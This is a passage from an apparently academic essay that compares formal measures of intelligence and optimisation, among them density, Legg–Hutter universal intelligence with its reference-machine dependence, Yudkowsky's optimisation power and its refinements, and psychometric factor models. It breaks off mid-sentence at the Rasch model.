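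An XOR gate is a circuit that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Choi puts its description at about four bits, one for the output of each combination of inputs. It has two possible outputs, so its density is log₂ 2 / 4 = 0.25. A lookup table, which stores an answer for every question, has a much lower density. With 1,000 entries of ten bits each, *C* is 10,000 and log₂ *N* is at most 9.97, so the density is at most about 0.001.

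Taken at face value, these numbers produce odd rankings. Choi estimates that describing a human brain by its synapses takes about 10¹⁴ bits, so a brain would need 2 to the power of 25 trillion independent outputs to match the gate's density. He accepts that a gate can have a higher density than a brain on a fixed range of tasks, just as a small flame can be hotter than a room that contains far more heat. The numbers also depend on how a system is described. Storing a network's weights in 16 bits each instead of 32 doubles its density, and describing a brain by its neurons instead of its synapses divides *C* by about ten thousand.

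For these reasons, Choi bases his argument on how density changes as the domain (the range of questions put to the system) grows. The multiplication method taught in schools needs about 567 bits for a table of the 81 products of single digits and perhaps another 100 for the rules for carrying. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, which he takes as *N*, the number of independent outputs, so the density is roughly 6.6*n*/667. It is 0.1 for ten-digit numbers and 1.0 for hundred-digit numbers, and it rises without limit. A lookup table for the same problems would need a hundred times as many entries for each extra digit, while log₂ *N* would rise by only 6.6, so its density would fall towards zero.

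In Choi's terms, a system knows a domain if its description stays fixed while its density grows without limit. A system that only memorises must grow with the domain. Changing the precision of the weights changes every density value but not whether the density keeps growing, so this criterion avoids the bookkeeping problem.

Choi says that density is always relative to a domain and a level of description, and that a brain answering questions is a different computational system from the same brain folding proteins. He doesn't consider this a defect, because he thinks intelligence is always intelligence at something, and he compares it to the way temperature is defined relative to a set of degrees of freedom. The comparison is only partly convincing, because different kinds of thermometer tend to give the same value for a cup of tea, while nothing makes two examiners choose the same domain.

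The criterion also requires an infinite domain, but no physical device can take inputs of unlimited length. Choi says that a circuit that adds fixed-width numbers computes sums without knowing addition, because wider numbers require a new circuit. Large language models also have a maximum input length, but he calls that limit an engineering constraint and concludes that the model knows its domain. It is hard to see what physical difference justifies treating the two limits differently. Unlimited growth seems to be a property of the abstract algorithm, not of any machine that runs it.

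Counting independent outputs is also difficult. Anyone who knows that 123 × 456 is 56,088 can find 124 × 456 by adding 456, so neighbouring products are not fully independent. Choi considers a refinement that allows for degrees of independence. The multiplication method then has only about 100 basic facts, which it recombines to produce every product, and its density settles at a constant as the numbers get longer. The density of a lookup table still falls towards zero, so the method remains distinguishable from memorisation. But the XOR gate's density is also constant, and Choi had classed the gate as computing without knowing. He leaves the refinement to future work and says that nobody has yet estimated *N* for a large language model, so the density has no measured value for the systems people most want to compare.

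Finally, the definition does not depend on whether the outputs are correct. A program that multiplied two numbers and then added seven would have about the same density as one that multiplied correctly. Choi calls such a system a powerful but poorly calibrated generaliser, and leaves correctness to whoever evaluates it. Suppose that in the four-situation example the right action is always to press the same button. Policies P and Q each press that button in some situations and the other button in the rest. Written as tables of four one-bit entries, both have a density of 0.25, although their expected utilities are 0.75 and 25. The best policy always presses the right button, so it has only one output and its density is zero.

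### The laws of physics as the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of a reference machine, so definitions of intelligence that use it do too. These include the best-known formal measure of machine intelligence, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which gives more weight to success in simpler environments. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015) proposed removing this dependence by using the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume, in cubic metres, of the smallest physical machine that can emit it.

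This deals with the machine that prints *Hamlet* from a one-bit program. The machine has to store the text of the play somewhere, which takes up space, so *Hamlet* no longer counts as simple. Özkural gives essentially this reply to Panu Raatikainen, who had argued that contrived reference machines are legitimate because no way of representing the computable functions is privileged. Özkural answers that any substantial reshuffling of the programs in a physical machine requires space or energy. This is a good reply to the use of contrived machines.

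The definition must also specify what counts as emitting a message and whether the machine may use outside help. Özkural imagines a device that emits photons, with a different frequency for each letter, but messages might rank differently if the device printed ink. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) defines a "self-contained" computation, which rules out power cords and internet connections. It also proposes several alternatives to volume, including energy and action (energy multiplied by time), with versions that include the construction of the machine. A bulky machine can use little energy, so ranking messages by energy may give a different order than ranking them by volume. Each of these quantities has a physical unit, but physics does not determine which one measures simplicity.

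Özkural makes a less obvious choice when he turns volumes into probabilities, as a theory of prediction requires. He gives a machine of volume *V* a weight proportional to e^(−λ*V*), so choosing λ means deciding how strongly to prefer small machines. He suggests that λ = 1 would be unbiased, though a smaller value might be preferable for physical reasons. But the effect of setting λ to 1 depends on the unit of volume. If volumes are in cubic metres, two machines that differ by a cubic millimetre have practically the same weight. In Planck units, which Özkural favours, a cubic millimetre is about 10⁹⁵ units, and the larger machine's weight is smaller by a factor of e to the power of 10⁹⁵. The choice of unit is harmless on a ratio scale, but here it determines whether a difference in size matters.

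The universe is also a poor reference machine in practice, because it comes without any knowledge of a particular problem. Ray Solomonoff had considered an objective machine and rejected it for this reason. In his second paper, Özkural calculates how much prior knowledge matters. The resources needed to find the pattern behind some data double with every additional bit of the pattern's complexity, and the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates that the universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations so far. A search without prior knowledge could therefore have used all of those operations without finding a pattern of more than about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. Özkural's solution is to attach a memory bank that holds the prior knowledge and to measure complexity relative to its contents. This makes the subjective part explicit, but someone still has to choose what the memory bank contains.

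In *Ultimate Intelligence Part III*, Özkural (2017) objects that the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence contains terms "like utility that do not have physical units". He replaces reward with a score for how well a physical mechanism models data. The score is high if short models give high probabilities to the answers that occur. He sums it over all possible sources of data in the observable universe, giving more weight to simpler sources. This removes utility, but the new score is a sum of products of probabilities, so it has no physical unit either.

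The goal has also changed from earning reward to predicting. Özkural defends this by arguing that all of an agent's intelligence comes from inference, and that adding up rewards or picking the action with the highest total merely builds constraints into the task. If he is right, an agent that follows policy P could be as intelligent as one that follows policy Q, provided it predicted the consequences of its actions equally well. Many people would agree, since a clever person can have strange aims. But an employer could not use such a measure to decide which of the two agents to put in charge of emergencies.

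### Accuracy per watt

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025), a preprint on running language models on local machines such as laptops, defines its measure as task accuracy per unit of power, a more modest engineering use of a physical unit. The study measures how accurately a range of models answer real-world queries and how efficiently different chips turn power into useful computation. Accuracy per watt improved 5.3 times between 2023 and 2025 because both models and chips got better. The study also finds that local chips have room for a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency compared with enterprise-grade systems.

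The study compares its results with an older trend, in which computing performance per watt doubled every year and a half from 1946 to 2009, or grew about 2.5 times every two years. The two rates are not directly comparable, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, while a computer's speed has no fixed ceiling. Once a model answers nearly every query correctly, only a reduction in power can raise its score much further. The 5.3 figure also depends on the set of queries. On a harder set, where the models of 2023 got almost nothing right, the same progress could look like a fiftyfold improvement.

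The denominator is physical, but it too involves choices. The watts might cover the chip alone, or also the memory, fans and power supply. Power also differs from energy. A device that draws 10 watts and takes an hour over a task uses 36,000 joules, while one that draws 100 watts and finishes in a minute uses 6,000. If both get the same answers right, the second has the lower accuracy per watt, even though it drains a battery less.

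Dividing by power can also reward very poor performance. On questions with four options, a circuit that guessed at random would be right a quarter of the time. If it drew a thousandth of a watt, it would score 250 per watt, over 8,000 times as much as a model that was right 90 per cent of the time and drew 30 watts. The ratio can still be used to compare models that are all good enough for a job, roughly as engineers use fuel economy to compare cars, but it cannot be read as an amount of intelligence. The study does not claim to have found a universal scale. It measures capability by how well local models respond to a subset of real-world queries, so the choice of tasks is part of the definition.

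*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), another preprint, inverts the ratio. It combines Landauer's minimum energy for erasing information with a view of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and derives bounds on how much intelligence a system can deliver for a given power. However, its general measure of intelligence is still based on task performance, so the bounds apply only after someone has chosen the tasks and how to score them.

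## Scoring an agent by how well it reaches goals

Accuracy per watt depends on who picks the queries. A test covering every possible task would seem to avoid that choice, and *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) proposed a definition of intelligence along these lines. Two years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, proposed a measure that works with a single task. It measures, in bits, how unlikely it is to do at least as well as the agent by chance.

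### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ. An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, from noughts and crosses to a simulated city. A program must be able to compute its behaviour or, if it behaves randomly, the probabilities. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ. This total can never exceed 1. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in effect the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference machine.

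Each extra bit in the program that describes an environment halves that environment's weight. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Each environment's rewards define the agent's goal there, so one chess environment might reward winning and another might reward losing.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. Under this weighting, an agent that bets on simple patterns will do better on average.

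*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. The razor is advice about what to believe, and showing that success in a simple environment should count for more takes a further argument. Simple environments are also not always easier than complex ones. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the longer journal version, gives the example of a complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

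The formula ranks some familiar agents as Legg and Hutter intended. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment but badly elsewhere. A simple program that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action, scores higher because it can exploit regularities in many environments.

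However, the weights fall very steeply as environments become more complex. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. A realistic simulation of a hospital ward would surely need a program of many thousands of bits, so skill at running one would add practically nothing to the score. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that the formula also ignores how much computation the agent does, so an agent that takes a century over each move can score as highly as one that answers at once.

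The cap on rewards also affects how the policies compare. If the four situations from the first section form one environment, and we divide the points by 100 to respect the cap, policy Q earns 0.25 and policy P earns 0.0075. If each situation is instead a separate environment in which the right action earns the full reward of 1, and the four are equally complex, they add three times as much to P's score as to Q's. The formula includes both kinds of environment, and their relative weights depend on how long their programs are.

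### Swapping the reference machine

A toy example shows how much the reference machine can matter. On machine *U*, a maze has complexity 2 and a market has complexity 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On machine *V*, which has convenient instructions for markets and awkward ones for mazes, the two complexities are swapped. One specialist earns the full reward in the maze and nothing elsewhere, while another does the same in the market. A generalist earns the full reward in both.

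| Agent | Score on *U* | Score on *V* |
|---|---|---|
| Maze specialist | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Market specialist | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| Generalist | 9/32 | 9/32 |

On *U* the maze specialist is eight times as intelligent as the market specialist, and on *V* the reverse is true. The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity allows this, since neither environment's complexity changes by more than 3 bits. But complexity is an exponent in this formula, so a difference of *c* bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2*ᶜ*, which is 8 for 3 bits and about 10³⁰ for 100 bits. The theorem's constant is not negligible here, because the environments that contribute most to the score have short programs.

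Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents that cope with many kinds of environment, at least if the machines are simple. The generalist in the table illustrates why. It beats both specialists on either machine because it does at least as well as they do in every environment.

When the test includes every computable environment, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment gives the full reward for one choice and nothing for the other. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses such environments to prove the result. Any ranking of agents therefore depends on how much weight each environment gets.

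### How bad a machine can be

Leike and Hutter also show how much someone can change the ranking by choosing the machine. They use AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter devised earlier. It considers every computable environment, weights each by simplicity, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it gets the highest possible score if it and the test use the same machine.

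One of their machines gives every agent the same score if only the rewards in the first *m* steps count. Every program on it begins with *m* extra bits, which determine whether the machine flips each of the agent's first *m* actions before the environment receives them. All patterns of flips have the same total weight, so the environment receives random actions in those steps no matter what the agent does.

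Another construction starts from any policy that a program can compute, such as always doing nothing. It adds an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows this policy, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent deviates. The new machine makes this environment so simple that AIXI is, say, 99 per cent sure of being in it. AIXI then expects a reward of at most about 0.0099 from deviating, so it follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Even if the real environment has no such penalty, AIXI never learns this, because it would have to deviate to find out.

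A predictor with an odd reference machine sees its mistakes and corrects them. According to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the machine changes the predictor's number of errors on a computable sequence by only a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee. If the policy it follows predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI will do the same, although random guessing would get half right.

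An AIXI built on a bad machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. If we change the test machine instead of AIXI, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to 0 while some other agent scores arbitrarily close to 1. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. On one of the machines in the paper, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending entirely on its first action.

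Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective. That is strong wording for a result about contrived machines, since the theorems do not show that two ordinary programming languages would give very different results. But they do show that the definition does not exclude contrived machines. Because the order of agents can reverse when the machine changes, the measure is not even an ordinal scale until someone chooses a machine.

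### Looking for a natural machine

One reply is to use only natural machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines they used are unnatural, but nobody has found a criterion that picks out the natural ones. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by imagining a process that moves from machine to machine and is more likely to move to one that is easy to simulate. Stable long-run probabilities for this process would have shown which machines are simplest without reference to any particular machine, but he proved that none exist.

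A more modest rule would require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter object that someone would then have to choose the standard machine. Judging by their own figures, the rule might also fail to exclude the threatening machine. With a threshold of 0.01, ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits to run on it. In the other direction, programs need at most about as many extra bits as it takes to describe the ordinary machine, the favoured policy and the threshold. That description is not very long if the policy is to do nothing.

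*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer that narrows the search without naming a machine. If some class of machines has properties that are desirable for learning from data, membership of the class must rule out arbitrary weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead proposes that people agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that each expects the others to choose. They could still write programs in their own languages by using interpreters.

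Agreeing on a machine would make scores reproducible, but two research communities that chose different machines could still disagree on which of two agents is more intelligent.

### A test made of random programs

The other reply is practical. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say there is no canonical universal machine, but they expect a fairly natural one to give a useful test of ordinary learning programs. They chose BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values. Their test generates random programs in this language, treats each one as an environment, and averages the rewards the agent earns.

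Random sampling gives simple environments more weight without anyone having to calculate their Kolmogorov complexity, because each extra bit halves a program's chance of being drawn. Some random programs never stop, so the test allows 1,000 steps of computation per turn and discards any program that needs more. About 90 per cent stay within the limit. The test also runs each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

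Legg and Veness also explain that a language like Lisp, which handles lists compactly, would make environments built on lists more common, while one like Prolog would favour logical rules. They consider using a complex machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge would come up as often in the test as it does in life. This would make the score more relevant, but the machine would then do little more than encode somebody's estimate of which challenges are likely.

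*Watts-Per-Intelligence* goes further in this direction and replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. The resulting score is no longer meant to be universal, but anyone can read the weights and dispute them. The original score is still used as a concept. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as a hypothetical continuum from human-level machines to superintelligence, and considers exact thresholds unnecessary because a rough order is enough for that purpose.

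### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure requires two things: an order of preference over the possible outcomes, and a reference distribution that describes what would happen without the agent. The optimisation power of an outcome *x* is

−log₂ (probability of an outcome at least as good as *x*).

An agent with 20 bits of optimisation power hits a target that random attempts would hit about once in a million tries, as Yudkowsky explains in *Optimization*. His example is a Toyota Corolla. Hardly any arrangements of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a car, and fewer still would make one as good. He also considers shuffling only the parts of its air conditioner. A random arrangement would again do badly, but there are far fewer possible arrangements. The optimisation power measured for the same car therefore depends heavily on what we imagine rearranging at random.

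The four-situation example has two actions in each situation, so there are 2⁴ = 16 policies. Treating them as equally likely is the same as tossing a coin for every action. Yudkowsky suggests comparing plans by their expected utility when outcomes are uncertain. The eight policies that choose the right action in the emergency all do better than the eight that choose the wrong one, which gives the following figures.

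| Policy | Expected utility | Policies at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 25.75 | 1 of 16 | 4 bits |
| Q | 25 | 8 of 16 | 1 bit |
| P | 0.75 | 9 of 16 | 0.83 bits |
| Always wrong | 0 | 16 of 16 | 0 bits |

Going from P to Q adds 24.25 points of expected utility but only 0.17 bits, while going from Q to the best policy adds 0.75 points but 3 bits. If the emergency were worth 4 points or a million instead of 100, every figure in the last column would stay the same, because the policies would still rank in the same order.

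*How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion from 2012, makes this objection in general terms. The measure is of how hard a solution is to find by chance, not how good it is, and we have no reason to fear a machine whose solution takes thousands more bits to find than a human's but is only slightly better. One reader replied that this is due to the problem being solved, since no amount of skill can add much if half of all solutions achieve 99 per cent of the possible value. That seems right, but it means we can't tell from the bits alone whether an agent has done something important.

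The odds that a random guess will succeed are also a poor guide to how clever an agent has to be. Another reader compared finding the missing number in an addition problem with finding values that make a long logical formula true. One can set up the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. A pocket calculator solves the first immediately, but nobody knows a method that solves every case of the second quickly.

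The figures also depend on the default chosen. Compared with an assistant who gets each situation right nine times in ten, the best policy has only 0.61 bits, Q has 0.15 and P has 0.04. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky uses this kind of shift to explain why people say that machines show no intelligence at all. In his account, people give credit only for what goes beyond what any human would find obvious.

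The bits also don't add up the way storage capacity does. Suppose an agent faces two copies of the example and we rank the 256 pairs of policies by total expected utility. Using the best policy twice has 8 bits, as one would hope. But using P twice has only 0.41 bits, less than using it once, because 193 of the 256 pairs do at least as well. Getting one of the two emergencies right by chance is enough to do so.

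These bits also differ from the bits of thermodynamics. Yudkowsky imagines a switch in an unknown position that will either save or destroy the world. Forcing it into the right position releases at least the heat that Landauer's principle requires for one bit, and the same minimum applies to a switch that controls a doorbell. The operation counts as optimisation because people care about the position of the switch, not about the heat.

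### Dividing by the resources used

With no limit on resources, the strongest optimiser is an exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky therefore suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and describes intelligence as efficient optimisation. By this standard evolution is stupid, because although it has produced butterflies, which human engineers can't yet build, it needed millions of species and an enormous amount of time.

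In the example, trying all 16 policies in all four situations takes 64 trials of an action. This finds the best policy, which has 4 bits, so the rate is 1/16 of a bit per trial. Trying the two actions separately in each situation finds the same policy in 8 trials, a rate of half a bit per trial. The ratio is higher for the better method, as it should be.

But this measure of efficiency favours skipping trials even more. An agent that tests only the two actions in the emergency, and tosses a coin for the routine requests, gets 1.82 bits on average from 2 trials, or 0.91 bits per trial. An agent that tosses a coin every time gets 1.06 bits on average from no trials, so its efficiency is infinite. A minimum performance standard would exclude such cases, though somebody would have to choose the minimum.

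The ratio is also a fair way to compare searches only if power grows in proportion to resources. The best of a thousand random attempts typically scores around 10 bits and the best of a million around 20, so a thousand times as much work only doubles the power. A fair comparison would have to plot power against resources for each search, and the two curves might cross.

Engineers also have to decide which resources to count. Time, energy and money can give different rankings, as with the ratios in the previous section, and if the agent's utility function already includes its electricity bill, dividing by energy counts that energy twice. The economist Robin Hanson raised a related problem when he commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* that rich and powerful people also achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he equates intelligence with efficient optimisation across many domains,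 not with bits in a single one, so the question of how to weight the domains remains.

### Giving credit for the size of gains

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, published in May 2023, looks for a version that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another. Utilities are on an interval scale, so changing their zero point or unit must not change the answer. Alex Altair, who works on the theory of optimisation, had already run into this problem in 2012 when he tried dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by its current level. Adding 1,000 to every utility makes the same improvement look tiny on that measure.

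One proposal in the 2023 post measures each outcome's utility as its gain over the worst outcome. The score is minus log₂ of the share of the gain expected by default that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change this share.

In the example, the always-wrong policy is the worst, with an expected utility of 0, and the expected utilities of all 16 policies add up to 206. The best policy accounts for 25.75 of this, or one eighth, so it has 3 bits. The policies at least as good as Q account for 203, or 98.5 per cent, so Q has only 0.021 bits, compared with 0.016 for P. The proposal barely distinguishes Q from P, although it was supposed to give more credit for large gains.

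The measure also lets an impossible policy change the scores of all the possible ones. Adding a seventeenth policy with an expected utility of minus one million and a default probability of zero makes all the real policies look almost equally good, because they are now measured from this new worst case. Their shares then depend only on how many of them there are. The best policy goes back to 4 bits, Q to 1 and P to 0.83. The post describes the effect differently, as pushing optimisation power towards zero, but the main fault is the same.

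Replacing the worst outcome with the default would make the formula divide by zero, because the expected gain over the default is, by definition, zero under the default distribution.

### Wentworth's equivalence

In 2021 the researcher John Wentworth found a way to turn utilities directly into bits. Give each outcome *x* the probability

*q*(*x*) = 2^*u*(*x*) / *Z*,

where *u*(*x*) is its utility and *Z* is the sum of 2^*u* over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. An ideal code for this distribution uses −log₂ *q*(*x*) bits to describe *x*, and this equals log₂ *Z* − *u*(*x*). Since *Z* is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility is also the one whose outcome takes the fewest bits to describe on average.

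Maximising utility is exactly equivalent to minimising description length, as the title of Wentworth's post states. This gives a precise meaning to the idea that an agent makes the world more predictable to someone who knows its goals. But the equivalence adds little to utility itself as a measure of optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that one extra unit of expected utility always corresponds to exactly one bit.

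In the example, Q's outcomes take 24.25 fewer bits to describe than P's, so this measure does reflect the size of the difference. But if we count each point as ten smaller points, the difference in bits becomes 242.5 even though the preferences stay the same. The number of bits therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for the utilities.

A reader of the 2023 post suggested that behaviour might fix the scale, because real agents only tend to choose the best option. If an agent picks an option of utility *u* with probability proportional to 2^*u*, the size of the units can be inferred from how consistently it chooses. The scale would then describe the agent's consistency, so a careless agent with strong preferences could look the same as a careful one with weak preferences.

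### Six conditions and what satisfies them

In August 2023 the researchers behind *Towards Measures of Optimisation* published a sequel that replaces trial and error with a proof. They consider a finite set of outcomes, a default distribution, the distribution that the agent's action brings about, and a utility function. They then list what a measure of optimisation should do:

1. It should change continuously when the probabilities or utilities change.
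2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number should make no difference.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities should make no difference.
4. It should be zero if the action leaves expected utility at its default level.
5. An action with higher expected utility should always score higher.
6. Tossing a coin between two actions should score the average of their scores, and likewise for other odds.

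Yudkowsky's measure violates the first, fourth and fifth. In the example, the default is to choose every action by coin toss, so an agent that does this should score zero, but it averages 1.06 bits. Q scores only 1 bit, although its expected utility is 25 and the coin-tosser's is 12.875.

Some measures satisfy all six conditions, but the proof shows that each is just expected utility with the zero at the default and some rule for choosing the unit. One reader of the earlier post had suggested using the standard deviation of the default distribution as the unit. For the 16 policies, the mean is 12.875 and the standard deviation is about 12.5, so the best policy is 1.03 standard deviations above the default, Q is 0.97 above it and P is 0.97 below. These figures reflect the stakes, stay the same under any rescaling and are unaffected by impossible outcomes. They look more useful than the bits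 for comparing two policies in the same problem.

The researchers' seventh, informal condition was that the measure should be interesting and not weird, as entropy gives insights that are hard to get from probabilities alone. They judged that rescaled expected utility does not meet this condition, so the "impossibility" is partly a matter of taste. They call the result moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure meets the first six conditions, but allow that a cleverer choice of unit might prove them wrong.

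The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the sixth condition. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would raise expected utility at least as much as the action did. The size is given as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, in bits, of how far apart two distributions are. An agent that causes great disruption for a small benefit gets no credit for the disruption. A separate term covers actions that make things worse.

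Suppose an emergency goes well half the time by default. In the sequel's version of the formula, raising the chance of success to 3/4 scores 0.21 bits, and raising it to 7/8 scores 0.60. Guaranteeing success scores infinitely many bits, because it reduces the probability of failure to zero when failure was possible by default. The formula satisfies the first five conditions if infinite values are allowed, but it can't distinguish between two agents that never fail.

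Altair questions the aim of the search. He holds that optimisation requires only an ordering of states, and that a system optimises when its state moves up that ordering, as when natural selection or a learning algorithm repeatedly finds something better. An agent needs utilities when it has to choose between gambles, such as a good chance of a modest gain and a smaller chance of a large one. On this view, Yudkowsky's measure is not defective for treating P and Q almost alike. That is reasonable for judging whether some process is pushing a system in a particular direction, but it doesn't help anyone decide which policy should handle emergencies.

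### Whose default distribution?

All these versions compare the result with what would have happened by default. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that the default probabilities describe an observer's beliefs rather than a fact about the world. Someone who understood an agent completely would know in advance where it would end up, so they would not find the result improbable. A programmer who wrote an optimising program would therefore have to say that it optimised nothing, and any system would count as less of an optimiser as people learned more about it.

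Altair replied that the measure instead uses the probability that someone would assign to the result if they believed no optimiser was present. The programmer can work out that probability as well as anyone, and knowing about the program does not change it. Altair also distinguished measuring optimisation from defining it. The bits only measure how far a system has moved up an order, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

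This deals with the paradox about the programmer, but we still have to work out what would happen without the optimiser. Suppose a friend who knows the city is driving you to the airport, and you fully expect to arrive. To calculate her optimisation power, you have to remove her aim but keep the car and the roads, perhaps by imagining random turns at each junction. Another commenter argued that finding the right default is practically the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a distribution that reflected this would already contain most of what we wanted to know about how hard the task is.

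The same discussion includes the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its owner puts the chance of the room ending up tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048, so if the robot succeeds, it has 11 bits of optimisation power. To avoid relying on the owner's beliefs, one could set up the same messy room many times, with and without the robot, and count how often it ends up tidy.

The experiment replaces beliefs with frequencies, which two observers can check. However, an empty room never becomes tidy on its own, so even over a thousand runs without the robot, the observed frequency is zero and the formula gives an infinite number of bits. To get a finite number, the experimenters must let something vary, such as whether people or pets wander in, and the result will depend on what they allow.

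Altair has suggested looking for a basis in Kolmogorov complexity instead. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same water in liquid form, whatever anyone believes about it. He suspects that a system is being optimised in an objective sense when its complexity falls, though he was still working on the mathematics at the time. The measure would again depend on the choice of reference machine, but the difference between ice and water is around 10²⁴ bits, so no ordinary choice would affect it noticeably. A harder problem is that falling complexity does not always mean success, since the robot could reduce the room's complexity further by throwing everything out.

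## What test scores measure, and on what scale

Universal intelligence adds up an agent's rewards over every computable environment, with weights fixed in advance. Psychologists instead started with people's scores on a few dozen tests and looked for a common quantity in them. AI researchers now do much the same with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In both fields, a statistical model turns many scores into one number, and the model's assumptions determine which comparisons between these numbers are meaningful.

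### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern across almost all mental tests. Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and the scores have these correlations, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Vocabulary | Number series | Block patterns | Digit recall |
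|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Number series | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Block patterns | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a way to reproduce a table like this from a small number of unobserved variables, and here one is enough. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the common factor. If nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between any two of them must equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 reproduce all six correlations, the first being 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Spearman called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. One factor rarely fits real tables this well, so analysts usually add narrower factors for groups of similar tests, such as verbal or spatial ones.

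Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores that the factor accounts for. In the example, this is 64 per cent for vocabulary but only 25 per cent for digit recall, and it averages 43.5 per cent across all the tests.

The analysis also estimates where each person stands relative to the others, but it provides no zero and no unit. By convention, testers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98 per cent of the reference population. The correlations would stay the same if everyone's scores rose by the same amount, and a population of identical people would have no *g*, however clever they were.

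### Correlations without a common cause

Spearman suggested that *g* might be a kind of mental energy that every test draws on. But Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a common factor doesn't prove a common cause. A common factor would also appear if the mind had no general ability, only 10,000 small, independent processes, and each test added up the strengths of a random selection of them. In such a model, vocabulary might use 64 per cent of the processes, number series 49, block patterns 36 and digit recall 25. Vocabulary and number series would then share about 31 per cent, which gives a correlation of 0.3136/√(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56. The other five correlations also match the table.

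In 2016, Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway developed a more realistic version called process overlap theory. Most tests need some general-purpose processes, such as holding a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, as well as processes specific to words or shapes. The general-purpose processes can act as bottlenecks, since a strong vocabulary doesn't help someone who has lost track of the question. In this theory, *g* summarises the overlap in processes between tests but doesn't cause anything.

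In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, the correlations arise because abilities that start out independent help each other develop. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit plus 0.3 times the other's final level. If the two limits are uncorrelated and equally variable, the final abilities still have a correlation of 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55.

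Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested mutualism in 2017 with data from 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single underlying factor. This is good evidence that the two abilities strengthen each other to some extent, but it doesn't show that mutualism explains all of the correlation among test scores. *g* also predicts success at school and at work, but a summary of many separate abilities would too.

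### Ability minus difficulty

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a different kind of model in 1960. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, and the probability of a right answer depends only on the difference:

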